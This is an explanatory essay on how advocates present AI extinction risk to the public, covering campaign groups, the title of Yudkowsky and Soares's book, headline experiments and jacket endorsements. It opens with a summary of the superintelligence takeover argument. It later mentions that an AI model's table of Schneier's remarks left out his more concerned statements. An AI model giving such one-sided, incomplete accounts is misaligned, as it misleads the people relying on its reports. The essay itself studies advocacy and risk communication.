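# How to present AI extinction risk to the public: titles, tone and endorsements

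## The claim, its communicators and their audiences

For about twenty years, a group of researchers and writers has argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The best-known version of the argument comes from the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. As Collier summarizes it in *More Was Possible*, an AI that is better than people at AI research improves itself, the improved system does the same, and the loop continues until a single AI exceeds all of humanity put together. By then, whatever values its makers tried to give it have warped into something alien. It bears people no malice, but keeping them alive is not the most efficient way to get what it wants. In a statement for US senators, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute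 (MIRI) compared this with how humans have wiped out many other species over the last 10,000 years, without hostility, because human goals conflicted with those species' interests. Existential risk is a slightly broader term than extinction risk because it also covers an equally permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

The claim is hard to explain to the public because it is abstract and concerns a system that nobody has yet built. A road-safety campaigner can show people a wrecked car, but MIRI's communications staff (2024) concede that no demonstration can really show the capabilities they fear most, because by the time one could, it would be too late. The claim also sounds like science fiction, and even people who dislike that association use it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, complains of warnings whose language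 recalls religion or science fiction, yet he opens the essay with a scene from the film *Contact* and borrows a chapter heading from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Experts also dispute the claim. According to Collier, most AI safety researchers doubt that one AI will suddenly surpass everybody, and they disagree about whether an AI takeover would mean extinction. Amodei rejects the idea that first principles show disaster to be inevitable or even probable, but he calls it a real risk.

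### From specialist forums to a mass audience

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superintelligence. He soon came to think the project was dangerous and redirected the institute, later renamed MIRI, towards preventing harm. The argument developed mostly between 2005 and 2008, on mailing lists, in white papers and on the group blogs *Overcoming Bias* and *LessWrong*, where readers needed the patience and interest to follow long debates. Books and magazines brought it to a slightly wider audience. In 2015 *The New Yorker* published "The Doomsday Invention", an article about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*.

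OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave the general public an AI system to try. Six months later, Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed a one-sentence statement about that risk. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), people then began using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world. Amodei describes the same shift among politicians, who focused on AI's risks in 2023 and 2024 and on its opportunities in 2025 and 2026.

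A second wave of public material followed. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* lists recent and rare examples of work truly meant for a lay audience: the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, the film *The AI Doc* (2026) and the warnings of the US senator Bernie Sanders. Amodei's 20,000-word essay appeared on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

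### The organisations

Five organisations run much of the public campaign. MIRI, the oldest of them, announced in 2024 that it was putting policy, communications and technical governance ahead of technical research. It aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It leaves protests to others and has said it would like a public face other than Yudkowsky.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose executive director is Dan Hendrycks, published the 2023 statement. CAIS's mission at the time was "to reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", according to Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the other well-known text of that year, an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. Two of FLI's leading figures, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, have since testified on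 superintelligence before the Canadian Parliament.

ControlAI concentrates on lawmakers. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, it proposes to design policies against the development of superintelligence, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and ask each of them to take a position. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside assessment, ControlAI's most visible activity in Britain has been briefing parliamentarians one-to-one on extinction risk and asking them to publicly support binding regulation. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff during the period covered by *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

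PauseAI, which started in 2023, organises volunteers in more than 15 countries to protest, write to politicians and meet them. It asks for a global pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty. PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leadership. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes use a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer to explain how the groups fit together. They place MIRI and ControlAI among the "Reformers", who work through institutions. PauseAI, as "Change Agent", organises ordinary citizens into a constituency that politicians can see and count. Although it runs protests, it rejects the role of "Rebel" because it wants them to look mainstream. MIRI's place among the Reformers shows that a group can work through governments and still be extremely blunt with them.

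### The audiences

MIRI names policymakers and their staff as its main audience. Its next priorities are the advisers policymakers trust, especially those with national security backgrounds, and the general public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. It also wants to keep arguing with deeply technical people because it believes only they can hold it to a high standard.

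Each of these groups can include both newcomers, who have heard little or nothing of the arguments for AI extinction risk, and informed sceptics, who have thought about AI risk and doubt the extinction claim. One text seldom suits both. Collier, who worries about superintelligence but finds MIRI's case weak, accepts that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses people who have not read the earlier debates. Her main complaint nevertheless draws on her knowledge of those debates. She says that Yudkowsky and Soares have not updated their views, and that the book repeats the case they were making in 2008 although AI systems now work quite differently. She also objects that it hardly defends the premise of a sudden leap in capability, on which she and many safety researchers disagree with MIRI.

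Audiences also judge the messenger, meaning the person or organization they see as the source of a message. They may also take a cue from an endorsement, which is a public statement by a named person that a book, text or campaign deserves attention or agreement.

### The direct and the incremental approach

Much of the disagreement about tactics is about the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without losing standing. The stated purpose of the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was to open up discussion of risks that people find difficult to raise, and to create common knowledge that many experts share the concern. Academics who worry in private may speak up once they know that others worry too.

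The direct approach means stating the full extinction claim openly from the start. Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to do the opposite, staying well inside the Overton window (the range of views the public finds acceptable) and protecting MIRI's credibility by never sounding weird. MIRI rejected this advice for three reasons. First, plenty of organisations already take the pragmatic line, many of them with staff who privately agree with MIRI, and none takes the candid one. Second, audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them. Third, and most important to MIRI, its demands are so large that only the "full unvarnished message" could move anyone to meet them. MIRI wants to "shatter" the Overton window, and expects some people to discount it or stop inviting it in the short term.

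ControlAI works on the same principle. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls that some people urged ControlAI to talk about current issues instead. He answers that 112 of the 150 or more UK lawmakers it briefed have supported its campaign. This shows that a blunt briefing does not necessarily put politicians off. It does not show whether milder wording would have won more support, because ControlAI did not brief a comparable group in milder terms.

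The incremental approach starts with milder or more familiar claims to keep the trust of institutions and sceptics. *tlevin's shortform* (2024) defended a version of it for policy work in Washington. In tlevin's experience, effective lobbyists there seek small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later. These wins are also hard to reverse. Radical proposals can make later progress harder, tlevin argued, because policymakers with very little time judge by signs of credibility and consensus, and they come to associate a whole side with unreasonable ideas. tlevin's example of progress was the reporting requirements in the US executive order on AI, which created an office and a legal authority that later governments could expand. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

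The replies to tlevin disagreed, and they offered mostly experience rather than the systematic studies tlevin had asked for. One respondent had asked some 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings, and none had complained of ideas that were too radical. The closest complaint was about visitors who did not understand why a proposal could not move faster. This testimony is useful, though people may be polite about radical ideas when an advocate asks. Another respondent, with long experience of Washington, said that Congress now passes fewer and larger bills, which favours large requests.

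In that exchange, tlevin thought the CAIS statement, which names extinction outright, was "great". But tlevin objected to Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, because people in Washington kept citing "bombing datacenters" as proof that those who worry about extinction want crazy things. The severity of the claim and the severity of the demand are therefore separate choices. A campaigner can say that AI may kill everyone and ask only for a reporting rule, or ask for a ban without mentioning extinction.

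Amodei illustrates the first combination. He writes openly about AI systems exterminating humanity but is more restrained about certainty and remedies. He thinks communicators should avoid "doomerism", admit that the danger may never materialise, and press for limited rules while evidence for stronger ones accumulates. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 sensational voices called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and the backlash left the issue polarised. But he also writes in the same essay that the trillions of dollars at stake make even the simplest restraints hard to pass, and money on that scale could have produced the same gridlock whatever tone anyone took. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei strikes down "anyone who speaks too plainly" and narrows the range of possible action while posing as a sensible middle.

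Both camps present their approach as plain honesty. MIRI says that it is "simply telling the truth as we know it", and Amodei asks those closest to the technology to "simply tell the truth". Both also expect their own approach to work better. MIRI believes that its bluntness has the best chance of success, while Amodei warns that extreme demands bring a backlash. These beliefs are convenient for both, since someone who is nearly certain of doom would find it painful to conclude that near-certainty puts people off, and someone with moderate views has an equal interest in believing that moderation persuades. Their confidence about tactics is weak evidence on its own, so experiments and polls matter here.

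### Four meanings of "reaching" an audience

Campaigners often talk of reaching people without saying what has to happen for them to count as reached. At least four things can:

- attention: people notice the message and stay with it long enough to take it in;
- belief: they come to think that the claim is true, or more likely than they had thought;
- priority: they rank the problem above others that compete for their time, money or vote;
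- action: they do something about it, such as writing to a representative or sponsoring a bill.

Groups that agree on the danger can still disagree about which of these is lacking. ControlAI holds that awareness "barely exists" among decision-makers and the public, so it works on attention and belief. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* maintains that most people already want AI to slow down, and that the gap is between belief and action. Da Rui and Fournes illustrate this gap with an imagined member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing, more or less believes it, and then does nothing because no voter has ever written to her about it. They report that a real member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They tell this story in an appeal for funds to build that support. Amodei closes by asking citizens and politicians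 to treat AI as more important than the thousands of other issues in the news.

Not everyone goes through the four in order. An extinction message is a public message whose main claim is that AI could kill everyone. A near-harm message concerns harms that people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or damage to children. Either kind of message can bring people to the same demonstration. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a march in which PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on the existing harms of AI, turned out in equal numbers. Some of those marchers may have acted without believing the extinction claim.

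An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. A campaign group delivers two leaflets in a town, each to 1,000 households. The text inside is the same, but one leaflet is headlined "AI will kill your children" and the other "Who checks the most powerful AI?"

| Out of 1,000 households (invented figures) | Stark headline | Mild headline |
|---|---|---|
| Read the leaflet to the end (attention) | 400 | 150 |
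| Think afterwards that the extinction risk is real (belief) | 90 | 100 |
| Name AI among their three most important issues (priority) | 40 | 15 |
| Write to their representative (action) | 5 | 12 |

The stark headline attracts far more readers and leads more people to rank AI higher among the issues they care about. It convinces slightly fewer of them, because many take it for a stunt, and it produces fewer than half as many letters, because some of the people it frightens decide that a letter would be useless. The stark leaflet is therefore the better choice for a group that wants to make AI an election issue, but a group that needs letters before a vote next month would choose the other.

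The example also shows a limitation of message tests, studies in which researchers show people different messages and compare their reactions. Participants usually have to look at the message they are given, so the results don't show whether it would have caught their attention. In the invented town, the mild leaflet convinced two thirds of its readers and the stark one fewer than a quarter. A test that compared only readers could show a large advantage for the mild wording, although the two leaflets convinced almost the same number of households.

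## Stark and mild titles

A book's title works much like the headlines on the two invented leaflets, which were otherwise identical. It has to catch the eye of people looking at other books. It also reaches many people who will never open the book and may take the title for the authors' whole position. People judge from the wording how sure the authors are and whether to trust anyone that sure. A title that attracts a lot of attention can therefore reduce trust in the authors.

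### From noun phrases to a sentence

Four earlier books described the dangers of advanced AI for general readers. The documentary maker James Barrat published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* in 2013. Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* followed in 2014, the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in 2017, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* in 2019.

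Barrat's title, *Our Final Invention*, is fairly stark, though it could also mean, harmlessly, that machines will do all the inventing after this. Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* lists danger as one of three topics. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* would suit a hopeful book, and Russell's *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* names a problem and hints at a solution. Despite their mild titles, Bostrom's and Russell's books both argue that machines more capable than people could bring catastrophe. None of the four titles is a sentence, so none makes a claim that readers can agree or disagree with.

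*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a full sentence, so someone who has seen only the cover can repeat, believe or dispute it. The US edition came out on 16 September 2025 with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, according to the bookshop Tattered Cover's listing (2025). The UK subtitle is *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, according to the publisher Penguin's page for the book. The US subtitle restates the threat as if it were settled and offers to explain it, while the UK one presents the book as one side of an argument. The difference hardly extends beyond the cover, because Penguin also tells shoppers that superintelligence would be "a global suicide bomb".

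### What "if" and "it" assert

The book's thesis is narrower than its title. Raemon quotes the thesis in full and explains its conditions in *The title is reasonable*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The table compares these conditions with what somebody can learn from the cover.

| Part of the claim | Meaning in the book | What a passer-by can recover |
|---|---|---|
| "If" | A condition; the authors do not confidently claim that superintelligence will come soon | The condition, though someone in a hurry may take it for a forecast |
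| "Anyone" | Any company or group, anywhere on the planet | All of it |
| "It" | AI smart enough to defeat humanity, which excludes narrow tools such as AI for medical research | Nothing from the title; the general subject from either subtitle |
| Methods (not in the title) | AI built with something like today's techniques and today's understanding | Nothing |
| "Everyone dies" | The death of every person on Earth | All of it |
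| Degree of certainty | Overwhelmingly likely, with remote exceptions | Apparent certainty |

A passer-by therefore learns how bad the outcome would be but not which machine would cause it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after the book, the computer scientist Aaronson calls the book "rather self-explanatorily-titled", then explains in brackets that "it" means "sufficiently powerful AI". The subtitles help, but "superhuman AI" is a loose term. Chess programs have played at a superhuman level for decades, and a newcomer could easily think the phrase means the next version of ChatGPT.

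The condition about methods matters most to informed readers. Developers train today's AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and even they cannot predict well what the next round of training will produce. Raemon takes "current techniques" to mean this opaque training. On that reading, someone who expects researchers to understand AI far better before anyone builds superintelligence does not contradict the thesis. That person may still reject the book's second thesis, that everyone should stop now.

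Readers of the book do see these conditions. According to *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a largely favourable review with one big disagreement, the text often states the title's claim with caveats. People who see only the cover get the claim without them.

### The authors' defence

Yudkowsky and Soares say they mean the title literally. Before publication, Yudkowsky told the journalist Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that people have long been reluctant to sound alarmist. He accepted that the book might put some people off, but said that someone at some point has to say what is happening and then see how the world responds.

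Soares describes the same reluctance in his announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*. He writes that many people are alarmed about AI, and that many of them worry about sounding alarmist. He wanted the book to "break that logjam" and bring the subject into the mainstream. The title would then work partly by affecting people who already agree. Once a large publisher has put such a blunt title on a cover, a worried professor can say something milder without being the most extreme voice in the discussion.

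The authors also deny that the title claims complete certainty. On the book's website, in a passage that Raemon quotes, they compare it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. A brilliant doctor might just manage to save the friend, who would be left paralysed, but nobody would put that in the warning. The comparison explains why a warning can leave out remote exceptions. It is less useful with a sceptic, because the vial is known to contain poison and the sceptic doubts that superintelligent AI is deadly. The authors also admit very little doubt, since in the same passage they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that superintelligent AI kills everyone.

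The book got Albergotti's attention but did not convince him. He read it with an open mind, it made him think, and he praised its explanation of why nobody fully understands today's AI models. But he still considered extinction "probably very unlikely", and he suspected that the argument annoys people because nothing could disprove it.

### Three complaints and the replies to them

Raemon's post is aimed at people who take AI risk seriously and still dislike the book's title. Raemon supports the book and ends by asking readers to buy it, but is much less sure than its authors, giving about a 60% chance that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence and about an 80% chance that the result would be an unrecoverable catastrophe.

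Some critics accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of exaggerating. Raemon replies that people exaggerate when they claim more than they believe, and that years of consistent writing show the two believe their title. This answers the charge of dishonesty, but it does not show that the title is true, and a passer-by cannot know how consistent their writing has been.

Others say the authors are wildly overconfident and that the whole field will lose credibility because of it. Raemon answers that they have made no obvious mistake in reasoning, and that the book leaves room for doubt. It gives several separate reasons why a superintelligence would want people dead, so a reader can reject most of them and still face a terrible outcome. Raemon also argues that a 1950s book called "Nuclear War Would Kill Us All" would probably have been wrong, because some people would have survived, but that its authors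 would not have been unreasonable and the lesson would have been much the same. This is a fair defence of how the authors reasoned, but the critics were also predicting how audiences would react, and even an honest and carefully argued book could still damage its allies' credibility.

Raemon has most sympathy for a third group, who regret that simple and extreme views get more attention than careful ones. Raemon agrees that public outreach favours sensationalism, but thinks an opposite bias is at least as important: people want to hear that things will be fine and that nothing major has to change. In the comments, Raemon calls this bias towards normality the worse of the two so far, because people complain more readily about alarm than about complacency. Raemon wants people with more careful views to publish them, but after a commenter objected, added a footnote conceding that such writing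 is at a disadvantage against sensational work.

Several commenters were not persuaded. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, had not finished the book, but his impression was that it defends a probability of death above 98%. He thinks nobody can justify such a figure on a question this complex with so little data. He writes that a probability above 20% would be "highly defensible" and would already support many of the same practical conclusions. He expects thoughtful readers to reject the stronger claim and regrets that the book makes it. Even so, he thinks the authors acted reasonably given their beliefs and that the book is probably still good on balance.

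Another AI safety researcher accused Raemon of a motte and bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. The bold claim here is that everyone will die on the present course, barring a miracle or a pause of perhaps 15 years or more, and the safer one is that superintelligence built directly with today's methods and understanding would kill everyone. The critic expects AI systems below superintelligence to do huge amounts of research first, so the methods will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence. If those earlier systems were trustworthy, he guesses things would turn out fine, because they could work out how to keep their successors safe.

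Raemon partly conceded the point, agreeing that people could reasonably dispute how far methods would have to change. But another commenter answered that the two claims are not far apart, because most people have never heard of the danger and would happily approve the training runs that the safe claim describes.

The disagreement is only partly about politeness. Nanda objects to the title's certainty, and the other researcher objects to how much "it" covers. Neither objection depends on whether the authors are sincere.

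### Would "everyone loses" have been better?

Raemon suggests a softer alternative, "If anyone builds it, everyone loses", but admits that it doesn't quite work. The aim was a title that everyone worried about existential risk could support without having to disclaim it.

Changing "dies" to "loses" in the title would win over some people who reject the literal version. One argument against "dies" is that a superintelligence might care about people very slightly and keep some alive, since this would take few of its resources. Someone who believes that could accept "loses" but not "dies". Raemon estimates that the change would raise the chance that the title is true from about 60% to about 80%.

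Changing "everyone dies" to "everyone loses" would not win over Nanda, because the new wording is just as certain. It also would not satisfy the researcher who objected to the breadth of "it", since that word stays the same. To meet Nanda's objection, the title would have needed "probably" or "might". Raemon would welcome a public case for "everyone probably dies but it's hard to know" from someone who holds that view.

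The softer title would confuse newcomers more. They already cannot tell what "it" is, and they would also have to guess what everyone loses. Jobs would be a natural guess. The real title at least makes the severity of the outcome clear on its own. Blurring that to please a small group who mostly already share the authors' concern seems unwise for a book aimed at a broad audience.

A hedge doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Albergotti's article for the news site Semafor mentioned a survey in which AI experts gave a median 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction. The first version misreported this as 5% of researchers believing AI would lead to extinction, and Semafor later corrected it.

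Raemon argues against softening the title, even if doing so would have pleased more allies. Raemon says Yudkowsky and Soares toned themselves down for about eight years because others told them they were bad at public relations. They believe that OpenAI meanwhile co-opted effective altruism, a movement that had taken up their cause, and started a dangerous race. That may explain why they distrust such advice, but it does not show that blunter language would have prevented the race. Raemon also argues that political movements often benefit from an extreme wing, because a moderate can say that a total shutdown goes too far and then ask for serious international coordination. tlevin's experience in Washington suggested instead that radical demands make moderates look bad too.

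A blunt title might also discourage people from endorsing the book. The announcement *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that its author expected this problem but found it much smaller than feared.

### What experiments on headlines have measured

Experiments on news headlines give some idea of how much a few grim words can affect readers. Editors at Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait, wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. Because the story stayed the same, a difference in clicks should come from the headline.

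Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained records of 22,743 of these experiments, run between January 2013 and April 2015. They fixed their hypotheses before they received the main data. They removed experiments without competing headlines, which left 12,448 experiments with 53,699 headlines, seen more than 205 million times in total. They then used standard word lists to count the positive and negative words in each headline.

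In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These are relative changes. The average rate was 1.39%, so if 100,000 people saw a typical headline, one more negative word would raise the number of clicks from about 1,390 to about 1,422. The effect was strongest for stories about government and the economy.

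Robertson and colleagues also used a separate word list to test particular emotions. They had predicted that fear would attract readers, but an increase of one standard deviation in the share of fear words lowered the odds of a click by 0.7%. The same increase in sad words raised the odds by 0.7%, and angry words made no clear difference. One explanation they offer is that earlier studies looked at what people share in public, while Upworthy's data record what people choose to read in private. A frightening headline might therefore be shared widely by people who want to warn their friends, but lose some readers who come across it alone.

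Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive, reports that about 22% of its experiments may not have randomized visitors properly, probably because of a caching fault between June 2013 and January 2014. Robertson's team repeated their analysis without the doubtful experiments and got nearly identical results. A second study, *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines. Matias reports that it also found more clicks for negative emotion words and for longer headlines, and that these findings held without the doubtful experiments. Both studies use the same archive, so the second does not independently confirm the findings with another audience.

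The results weakly support using a stark title to get attention. They do not show that the starkest wording is best, because negative words and fear words had opposite effects, and "dies" could count as negative, sad and frightening. Buying and reading a book also takes money and several hours, while a click is free and takes a second. Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks over the years, which the researchers think may be because readers had become used to the style. The first book with a title like this one may therefore have an advantage that a fifth would not. Clicks also don't measure whether readers believed the story or acted on it.

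A direct test would show the same book page to randomly chosen visitors under different titles and count how many read on. It would then ask all the visitors what they thought the authors were claiming and whether they believed it. When Soares announced the book, a commenter who disliked the cover said that only wide public approval and tests of alternative covers would change his mind. Another commenter thought such data would be fairly easy to get and wanted it to come from people who buy books at airports rather than from LessWrong readers.

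### The sales record

The book became a bestseller. The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), an unofficial copy of the *New York Times* list for 5 October 2025, lists it at number 8 in its first week. It also reached number 7 on the newspaper's combined print and e-book list, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. A commenter there noticed that the book had few Amazon reviews and wondered what the ranking meant. A rank compares a book's sales with those of other books that week, without giving the number of copies sold.

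The title's effect also can't be separated from that of the campaign behind it. In his announcement, Soares asked supporters to order the book months ahead, because advance orders count as first-week sales. The publisher had told the authors that 10,000 advance orders would give the book a good chance of making the bestseller list and that 20,000 would be "a big deal". MIRI put a lot of its resources into the launch. Soares offered to help supporters with large followings time their posts, and invited those with famous friends to contact him about endorsements. Aaronson passed on the request for advance orders to his readers. Many of the first buyers probably knew the authors' work already and would have bought the book under any title.

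The other books on the list show that there are many ways to get on it. The actor Matthew McConaughey was at number 1 with *Poems & Prayers*. Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, which warns about smartphones and children under a much calmer title, was one place above Yudkowsky and Soares's book and in its 78th week on the list. High sales also don't show that a stark warning is sound. A commenter on the announcement of the new endorsements gave *The Population Bomb* as an example of a book that sold well without being good. Paul Ehrlich predicted in that 1968 book that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, but famine on that scale did not come.

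Even with full sales figures from America, where the subtitle was harsher, and Britain, where it was milder, we could not isolate the effect of the wording. The two countries also differ in their publishers, their press and the number of readers who already followed the authors.

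## What an endorsement on a book tells a reader

A reader who knows nothing about AI cannot tell from the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* whether the authors are serious researchers or cranks. Reading the book may not settle this either, because a fluent crank can sound like an expert on an unfamiliar subject. The endorsements on the jacket can help. Ben Bernanke, a Nobel-winning economist and former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, endorsed the book. He may not be able to check a claim about how AI systems learn, but he can recognise careless reasoning, and he would embarrass himself by praising nonsense. His endorsement is therefore a reason to think that the authors are not cranks, though a much weaker reason to think that superintelligence would kill everyone.

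Endorsements matter most to readers who cannot judge the argument for themselves. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on weighing evidence, illustrates this with a sprinkler that tends to run at night. Knowing that it is night helps someone guess whether the pavement is wet, but the time of day adds nothing once they know whether the sprinkler is on. Likewise, an AI researcher who has followed the book's argument step by step learns little from hearing that Bernanke found it compelling, while a newcomer may have no better evidence.

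### What the endorsers vouch for

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes praise from 23 people. An endorser may be saying that the book's claim is true, that the book is worth reading, or only that its subject matters. The table sorts nine endorsements by their main point, though several make more than one.

| Endorser | Background | What the endorsement mainly vouches for |
|---|---|---|
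| Jon Wolfsthal | Former White House adviser on nuclear security | The claim: the authors make a "compelling case" that annihilation is almost certain |
| George Church | Harvard geneticist | The claim: people can and should stop superhuman AI "from killing us all" |
| Stephen Fry | Actor and writer | The claim and the book: humanity is sleepwalking into disaster, and every leader should read this |
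| Mark Ruffalo | Actor | A milder claim: superhuman AI is an existential threat if it goes "unchecked" |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist | The book: a clear and compelling account of risks that AI "could" pose |
| Bruce Schneier | Computer security expert | The book: sceptics and believers both need to understand its arguments |
| R.P. Eddy | Former director at the White House National Security Council | The subject: people should wake up and demand guardrails, though he is still "betting on humanity" |
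| Suzanne Spaulding | Former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security | The subject: it demands attention, whether or not the reader agrees with the book |
| Jack Shanahan | Retired general, first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center | The subject and the proposals: they deserve serious consideration, though he doubts the extinction claim |

Few of the nine endorsers come close to asserting the title's claim. Wolfsthal comes closest, but even he says the authors make a compelling case, which is slightly weaker than saying they are right.

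Shanahan writes that he is sceptical that the current course of AI development will lead to human extinction, though he allows that this may be a failure of his imagination. He still thinks governments should consider the authors' proposals, and because he doubts their main claim, he is not simply helping people who share his views. This makes his endorsement good evidence that the authors are not cranks, but his statement is also slight evidence against the book's main claim.

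Readers could easily misunderstand Schneier's endorsement, because he had publicly rejected the extinction claim two years earlier. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) explained that he had signed the CAIS statement that week without paying enough attention to the word "extinction". He did not think AI posed that risk, and grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war as something to take seriously but not panic about. A few months later, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, he criticised "doomsayers" whose warnings could distract people from more immediate problems.

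A LessWrong user who wanted to show that Schneier was a sceptic posted a table of his remarks compiled by o3, an OpenAI language model. The quotations are nearly exact, but o3 left out remarks in which he takes the risks seriously. In the first post Schneier also says that people should worry about catastrophic risks from AI and robotics, because these systems act directly on the physical world. In the later essay he says that nobody should dismiss the nightmare scenarios out of hand. In his endorsement he calls the risks of AI "very real" and does not mention extinction, which fits what he already believed and does not show that the book changed his mind.

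A reader may also see only part of what an endorser wrote. The website has a shorter selection, *Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which keeps Shanahan's doubt but omits Spaulding's remark that readers need not agree with the book and Schneier's sentence about sceptics and believers. Publishers routinely shorten praise, and none of these cuts reverses anyone's meaning. But without her remark, Spaulding seems to agree with the authors more than she does in her full endorsement.

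### How the authors obtained the praise

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay that urges people to state their fears about AI plainly, Soares (2025) says the team sent cold emails to famous people such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey and got few replies. A number of media personalities said they don't really endorse books, but many of them invited the authors onto their shows.

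Distant personal connections worked far better. Soares gives the example of a friend who had grown up with the son of a well-connected economist, and says the team reached Bernanke, Church and Fry through connections like this. Almost everyone they reached this way thought the subject was important or was shocked by it, and most gave a solid endorsement. Soares could not recall any such attempt failing, but suspected he had forgotten a few.

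Soares's clearest figures are for national security professionals. He thinks the team approached only seven. Five praised the book strongly, Shanahan gave a qualified statement, and the seventh claimed to have no time, which Soares admits may have been a polite way of showing no interest. This is an impressive response, but people can praise a book strongly without agreeing with it. Soares presumably counts Spaulding among the five, and she took care not to commit herself to the book's predictions.

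Most people who work in AI declined to comment on the book, and so did most elected officials. *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the same reluctance among members of Congress, people in the executive branch and their staff, many of whom praised the book in private. Their silence is hard to interpret. An AI researcher may decline because the book seems wrong, an employer would object, or the argument is only partly convincing. Few of the endorsers are among the people best able to check the technical argument. The exceptions include the computer scientists Bart Selman and Scott Aaronson and the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, but all three had already said publicly that they were seriously worried.

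Nobody can calculate an overall response rate. Soares says the team tried to record every attempt in a table, which "quickly devolved into chaos".

### The objection that praise is filtered evidence

One reader of the LessWrong announcement objected that the endorsements were filtered evidence, meaning evidence that somebody has selected before showing it. The authors had used their connections to send the book to famous people and then published the favourable replies. The reader thought the praise would carry weight only if the team had sent the book to sceptics.

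Yudkowsky explained the general problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), 18 years before the book came out. He imagines a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time, with heads and tails equally likely to be the favoured side. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. What the listener should conclude depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing how they landed, the chance that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to about 89%. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the same report implies that the other seven flips were tails, and the chance falls to about 6%.

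Readers of a book jacket see who endorsed the book but not who refused, and they usually do not know how many people the authors asked.

One reply on LessWrong was that people use filtered evidence all the time. For example, an employer learns something from a job applicant's references even though the applicant chose them. The objector answered that an applicant has to choose from the few people who have worked with them and know them well, while an author can ask a very large number of people, most of whom are in no special position to know whether the book is right. The objector withdrew the claim that endorsements are worthless, since an author's failure to find anyone to praise a book would reveal something about it, but still considered them very weak evidence and thought readers normally ignore them.

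A member of the book's team replied that, apart from some obvious allies, they had mostly asked people whose endorsement would help rather than people they expected to agree. This person would have predicted that Bernanke, Church, Schneier, Shanahan and Spaulding would dislike the book. This partly answers the objection, because the team did not ask only its allies, but the endorsements are still filtered because anyone who disliked the book could choose not to reply.

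Yudkowsky's essay also warns against using the filter as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome evidence. People who already know both sides of a dispute should still take account of a selected fact, because they have some idea of what the speaker left out. People hearing about the dispute for the first time, and from only one side, need to be much more careful. This is awkward for anyone who uses endorsements to reach the public, because newcomers have the most use for endorsements and are the least able to allow for how they were selected.

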